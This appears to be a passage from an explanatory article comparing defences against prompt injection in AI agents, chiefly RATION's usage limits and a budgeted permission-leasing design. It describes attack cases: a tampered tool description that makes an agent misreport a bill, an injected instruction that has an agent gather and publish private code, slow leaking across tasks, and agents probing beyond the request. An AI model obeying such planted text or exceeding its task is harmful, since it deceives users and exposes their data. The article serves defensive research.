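The researchers tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The hardest, DTap, covers 14 fields of work, including medicine, finance and coding, and an AI agent wrote its attacks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. The other two, AgentDojo and ASB, are older. The agent being tested ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap and on GPT-4.1 for the other three. The researchers built each policy from four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest.

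In the table, the first figure in each cell is for an agent with no defence and the second is for one with RATION.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → under 0.1% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
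| ASB | 46.8% → 0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

With RATION, agents completed more tasks when under attack, probably because an agent that drops the attacker's instruction goes back to the user's. Without an attack, task completion on AgentDyn fell by five points, which is well within the margin of error.

Some of these results look more impressive than they are because of the model used. With no defence, none of the attacks in AgentDyn and only 0.2% of those in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4, so Du and colleagues used the older GPT-4.1 for those benchmarks. DTap is the better guide to current systems, and about one in six of its attacks still succeeded.

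They also compared RATION with 13 other defences that work outside the model. These are the results on DTap:

| Type of defence | Systems | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and labels in the prompt | Sandwich, Instructional, Spotlighting | 31–33% | 64–66% |
| Detectors that look for injected text | PI Detector, Prompt Guard 2, DataSentinel | 22–38% | 44–65% |
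| Rerunning the agent to see what prompted a call | MELON, AttriGuard | 27–28% | 55–58% |
| Keeping the part that reads outside text away from the part that acts | CaMeL, Twin Agent | 21–28% | 55–58% |
| Limits on tools or individual calls | Tool Filter, Progent, DRIFT | 11–31% | 27–63% |
| RATION | | 17% | 69% |

RATION's main achievement is keeping agents useful while stopping most attacks. On DTap, only Tool Filter stopped more attacks than RATION, but agents using Tool Filter completed just 27% of their tasks. On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but agents using it completed no tasks.

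RATION protected some fields much better than others. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40.6% to 4.0% in customer service, but only from 69.7% to 35.3% in coding and from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. Du and colleagues note that a tool which accepts free-form commands gives the monitor little structure to check, which may partly explain the coding result. The medical tasks included making diagnoses and choosing billing codes, where the answer itself can cause harm. The hospital shouldn't rely on RATION alone for that kind of work.

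RATION increased token use by about a third on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks. The extra model calls happen before the task starts, and the checks during the task need none.

### Which rules did the work

The researchers also switched on the rules one group at a time. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Rules in force | DTap, telecom tasks only | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
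| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| … and the user's total limits | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| … and the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| … and the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

On the telecom tasks, attack success fell by 35.9 points, and the rules that keep a running total account for only 2.5 of them. On AgentDyn, they account for 17.8 of 52.3 points, or about a third. These shares might change if the rules were switched on in another order. Even so, most of the protection came from limiting single actions and tools to the task at hand, which doesn't require a running total.

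The thresholds from past runs, the most novel part of RATION, added no protection against attacks on the telecom tasks, though they added 4.5 points on AgentDyn. Setting them at the 80th percentile or the highest value in the past runs changed attack success by less than half a point.

Running totals may be more useful when nobody is attacking. In another test, a web page that the agent needed was missing. In 10 of 12 runs with no defence, the agent started probing parts of the site that the user had never mentioned. This happened in 3 of 12 runs with the best rival defence and in none with RATION. Each extra attempt looked like a reasonable way to recover from the error, but together they went far beyond the request. Twelve runs is a small sample, and the researchers did not test which of RATION's rules prevented the probing.

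### Other models and determined attackers

RATION needs no access to a model's weights, so an operator can use it with any model. Du and colleagues tested five models on DTap, including the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The averages below are derived from their published results across the 14 fields.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 25% |
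| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 27% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 24% | 10% |

The models ran inside different agent software, so the results aren't a reliable ranking of the models themselves. But the open-weight models were no easier to protect or to fool than the others.

With open weights, an operator can also retrain the model to ignore injected instructions. On AgentDojo, one type of attack succeeded 1.9% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way. Adding RATION reduced the rate to 0.5%.

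Real attackers adapt to defences, so the researchers also tested RATION against an automated attacker on the telecom tasks. They gave the attacker a description of RATION and let it run the agent up to 200 times per task, refining its planted text after each attempt. The better of two automated attack methods succeeded on 15.7% of tasks, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's original attacks.

Every successful attack involved tampering with a tool's description, which RATION assumes is trustworthy. In one case, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description, telling the agent to round amounts up to the next $10. The agent found the correct customer's bill of $75.89 but reported $80. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, both attack methods succeeded only 1.2% of the time. An operator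 can do the same for its own tools, but may have less control over tools from outside companies.

RATION also needs a record of past work, which a new system lacks. Du and colleagues tried building the policies from requests invented by a language model. Protection hardly changed, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%. To fit an agent's job, the limits must be based on realistic examples of that job.

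### Charging for permissions that an agent holds

RATION counts what an agent does. Parkinson and colleagues, at two universities in Manchester, propose charging an agent by the minute for the permissions it holds, an approach they call elastic least privilege.

An agent starts with a small set of free permissions. It can ask for more, up to a limit chosen by its owner, and receives each one on a lease. A read permission might last up to 60 minutes and a write permission up to 20. The agent loses the permission when the lease ends, when it gives the permission back or when its budget runs out. The budget refills slowly.

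The price of the extra permissions is

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to the lethal trifecta of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out. It is 1.5 with one of these present and 3 with two. The system never grants a permission that would add the third. It also keeps a record of past access, so an agent that has read private data can't give back that permission and then publish.

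Each h starts at 1 and rises with recent requests. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to the next request's h, and one made half an hour ago adds 0.125.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. Asked to fix a fault in a public project, it first takes permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it adds permission to write, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and after another six minutes it returns both. The job uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

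Later, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It asks to read one private repository (a project's store of code) after another, and its use of the budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The budget won't cover a ninth repository, so the system sends the owner a single question about 22 repositories, which looks very odd for a task meant to summarise reported problems. Soon afterwards the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The ban on the dangerous combination stops it from publishing anything, while the budget only limits how much private code it can read and for how long.

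The two designs respond to persistence in opposite ways. RATION's thresholds rise each time an agent exceeds them, while under elastic least privilege, repeated requests use up more of the agent's budget. Elastic least privilege is safer against a hijacked agent but harder on an honest one with an unusually long job, because that agent must wait for the budget to refill or for the owner to approve more. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop legitimate work.

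RATION has been through far more testing. Parkinson and colleagues offer a design and a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make its behaviour visible. They ran no experiment with a real agent, so it is unknown whether a model would pick a permission that uses less of its budget when it sees how much each one uses. They cite a study in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases, which suggests room for improvement. The budget would still limit an agent that ignored this information, provided every credential the agent can reach comes from the system that deducts from the budget.

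### What a count misses

A single action can do all the damage even when every count is normal. Suppose the hospital's agent sends one discharge letter to the right doctor, but the letter gives the wrong dose or includes a paragraph from another patient's record. The agent has used an allowed tool once, for an approved recipient. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget has this weakness too, since a disclosure can take seconds, and they would ban irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

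Counts also depend on how the tools divide up the work. An agent that opens 300 patient records one at a time makes 300 calls and will probably trigger a pause. If the record system has an export function, the agent can export all 300 in one call. This might exceed the token threshold if the agent reads the exported file, but not if it only passes the file on. The hospital could add its own count of patients per task, and Du and colleagues expect operators to extend the system in this way.

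An attacker can also avoid RATION's thresholds by working slowly. The totals cover one task and reset for the next, so an agent that leaks two records in each of 50 tasks may never reach a threshold. JASON's tokens would have been better at catching this, because a person's allowance was meant to last for a year. The hospital could keep a second total for each agent across all its tasks, although a limit high enough for a month of legitimate work would also allow some slow theft.

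RATION assumes that the person making the request is honest. If a fraudster asks an agent to send a thousand emails, the Provisioner has no limit to enforce. The company that delivers the emails can still keep its own count, which the fraudster can't reset.
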